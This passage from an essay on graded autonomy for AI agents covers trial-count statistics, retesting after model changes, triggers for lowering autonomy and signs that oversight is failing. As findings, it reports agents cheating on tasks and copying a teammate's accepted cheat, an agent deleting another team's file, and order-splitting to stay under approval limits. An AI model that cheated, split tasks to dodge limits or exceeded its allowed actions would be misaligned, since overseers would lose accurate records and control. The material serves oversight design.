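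Feng and colleagues also suggest a test for grading an agent's autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then add human help until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level. The test seems to mix autonomy with ability, which the essay otherwise keeps apart. An agent that never asks before acting, and often fails, could be graded at a low level because it needs a lot of help. A certifier should also count how often the agent acts when it should have asked.

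### What should earn a higher level

An operator can raise a function's permitted level by adding a tested safeguard that improves the function's ratings. Without such a safeguard, a senior manager can make an exception if the agent has a good enough record. A simple rule determines how long that record must be.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

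*p* = 3/*n*

An operator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 47,000 in total. The table applies the rule to the agent that orders spare parts, which places 2,000 small orders and 50 large ones a year.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be | Time needed for small orders | Time needed for large orders |
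|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 days | 10 weeks |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9 days | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 8 weeks | 6 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15 years | 600 years |

A good record is therefore a practical basis for granting autonomy in frequent, minor tasks, but rare and grave ones have to rely on safeguards. Testing in a simulator is faster than building a record in real work. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition to show that damage occurs in less than 1% of them. But simulated runs are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real work.

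Taneja and Weber criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, which leaves a failure rate of 25.9% possible. This evidence is even weaker if the operator restarts the count after each failure, because an agent that gets 30% of its actions wrong will still get ten right in a row after about 115 attempts on average. The operator should fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. The record may also reflect the reviewer more than the agent, since a reviewer who approves everything will produce a perfect record.

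The rule also requires independent trials. If a tester runs 300 different orders 100 times each and the agent treats every copy alike, the 30,000 results count as only 300. Developers' reports can be hard to use for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or almost zero failures from several AI companies. One report counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted whole tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A percentage without the number of trials can't support any bound.

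Even a very low failure rate per action can add up. At one failure in 10,000, an agent that places 2,000 orders a year has an 18% chance of at least one failure in that time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that the risk from repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress. Suppose breaking into a system takes three steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding at each. It needs about 1,110 tries on average if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 30 if it keeps its progress. Clearing an agent's files and temporary logins between tasks is therefore a useful safeguard.

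Two newer methods make better use of a trial period. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade the AI's answers in a pilot, and the operator picks the rule that releases the most answers without review while keeping errors below a set limit. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), testers continue until the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure is below a threshold. Both methods assume that the real work will resemble the tests.

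### When the model or the setting changes

Clean trials are direct evidence only about the system tested. If a supplier replaces the model after 30,000 clean trials, the operator has no clean trials of the new one. The old record is still some evidence if the change is small, but nobody can tell from the size of the update how strong that evidence is. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even changing how often a robot receives commands, or how much of its recent past it can see, alters the system that the researchers tested.

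Changing an agent's surroundings can matter as much as changing its model. In Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads, 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An office that tested its agent alone and then let it read other agents' work would not have tested it under the conditions in which it operates.

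Differences between models can also be very large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. These are some of the results, averaged over 25 scenarios:

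| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The function still determines the highest level any agent may have. But the written permission should also name the model and version that passed the tests, because another model from the same company may behave differently. An operator that switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money would get an agent that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests.

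The figures don't estimate how often an agent would cheat in a benefits office. Small differences between models mean little, since the range for a single model can be wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested, so an operator should choose a test that matches the harm it fears. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in material they read.

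### When to lower a level

The operator should write down the triggers before it raises a level, while nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its tools | Return to the previous level until the new version passes the tests |
| A safeguard fails its test | Use the level the decision table gives without it |
| Another function begins to rely on this one | Rate the function again before connecting them |
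| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Move from level 4 to level 2 |
| Part of the log is missing | Stop the agent until somebody explains the gap |
| Another operator reports a serious failure with the same model | Lower the level until the cause is clear |
| Errors exceed the expected number | Lower the level and investigate |

The 2,000 small orders show how to set the last trigger. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000 orders, it has an 18% chance of at least one failure a year but less than a 2% chance of two or more. One failure is therefore a reason to investigate, and a second is a good reason to lower the level. A failure that causes serious harm should lower it immediately, even if it is the first.

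Any supervisor on duty should be able to lower an AI's permitted level of autonomy, but raising it should require a senior manager's signature. Anthropic did something similar when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some reductions will prove unnecessary, but a few days of extra approvals usually do less harm than repeating a serious error.

### Why lowering it may be hard

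Suppose 40 caseworkers each decide 25 claims a day. The office lets an AI agent decide claims alone and keeps five caseworkers for complaints. A year later, a trigger requires people to resume deciding claims. The five can handle 125 of the day's 1,000 claims, so the backlog grows by 875 a day. If hiring and training take six months, the backlog passes 100,000 claims. The office will be tempted to ignore the trigger, because following it would hurt claimants too.

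Staff who remain may also have lost skill. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared these two periods, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

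Raising a level can therefore be hard to reverse, even if every action the agent takes is easy to undo. The office could give caseworkers a random tenth of the claims to decide without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep some of them in practice and provide a regular check on the agent, but it would occupy only four caseworkers, who couldn't do the work of a staff of 40. The office also needs people it can borrow, and a rule that existing payments continue while they catch up.

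### Signs that the scheme is failing

Most failures of the scheme itself leave traces in ordinary records.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve in seconds | Compare the time spent with the time it takes to read the request | The requests are trivial and shouldn't need approval |
| Tasks cluster just below a limit | Count orders slightly below and slightly above it | Many parts happen to cost that much |
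| Ratings go down but never up | List every change and who asked for it | New safeguards really did reduce the harm |
| Nobody practises the fallback | Ask for the date and results of the last drill | A real outage recently served as the test |

More frequent automatic approval and approval fatigue can produce the first sign even among careful staff. Planting errors for reviewers to find shows whether the fast ones are skilled or just agreeing.

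Splitting tasks is an old way to avoid a limit. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000, and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is a crime. An agent might split orders without intending to deceive anyone, simply because small orders go through and large ones don't. If the spare-parts agent places 60 orders between €4,500 and €5,000 and the buyers approve only two between €5,000 and €5,500, the operator should add up orders by supplier and project and apply the limit to the total.

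Ratings that never rise are harder to notice because each one may have been correct at first, before other systems came to rely on the function. If an operator has reviewed 200 ratings over three years and raised none, an outsider should re-rate a random 20 without seeing the existing ratings.
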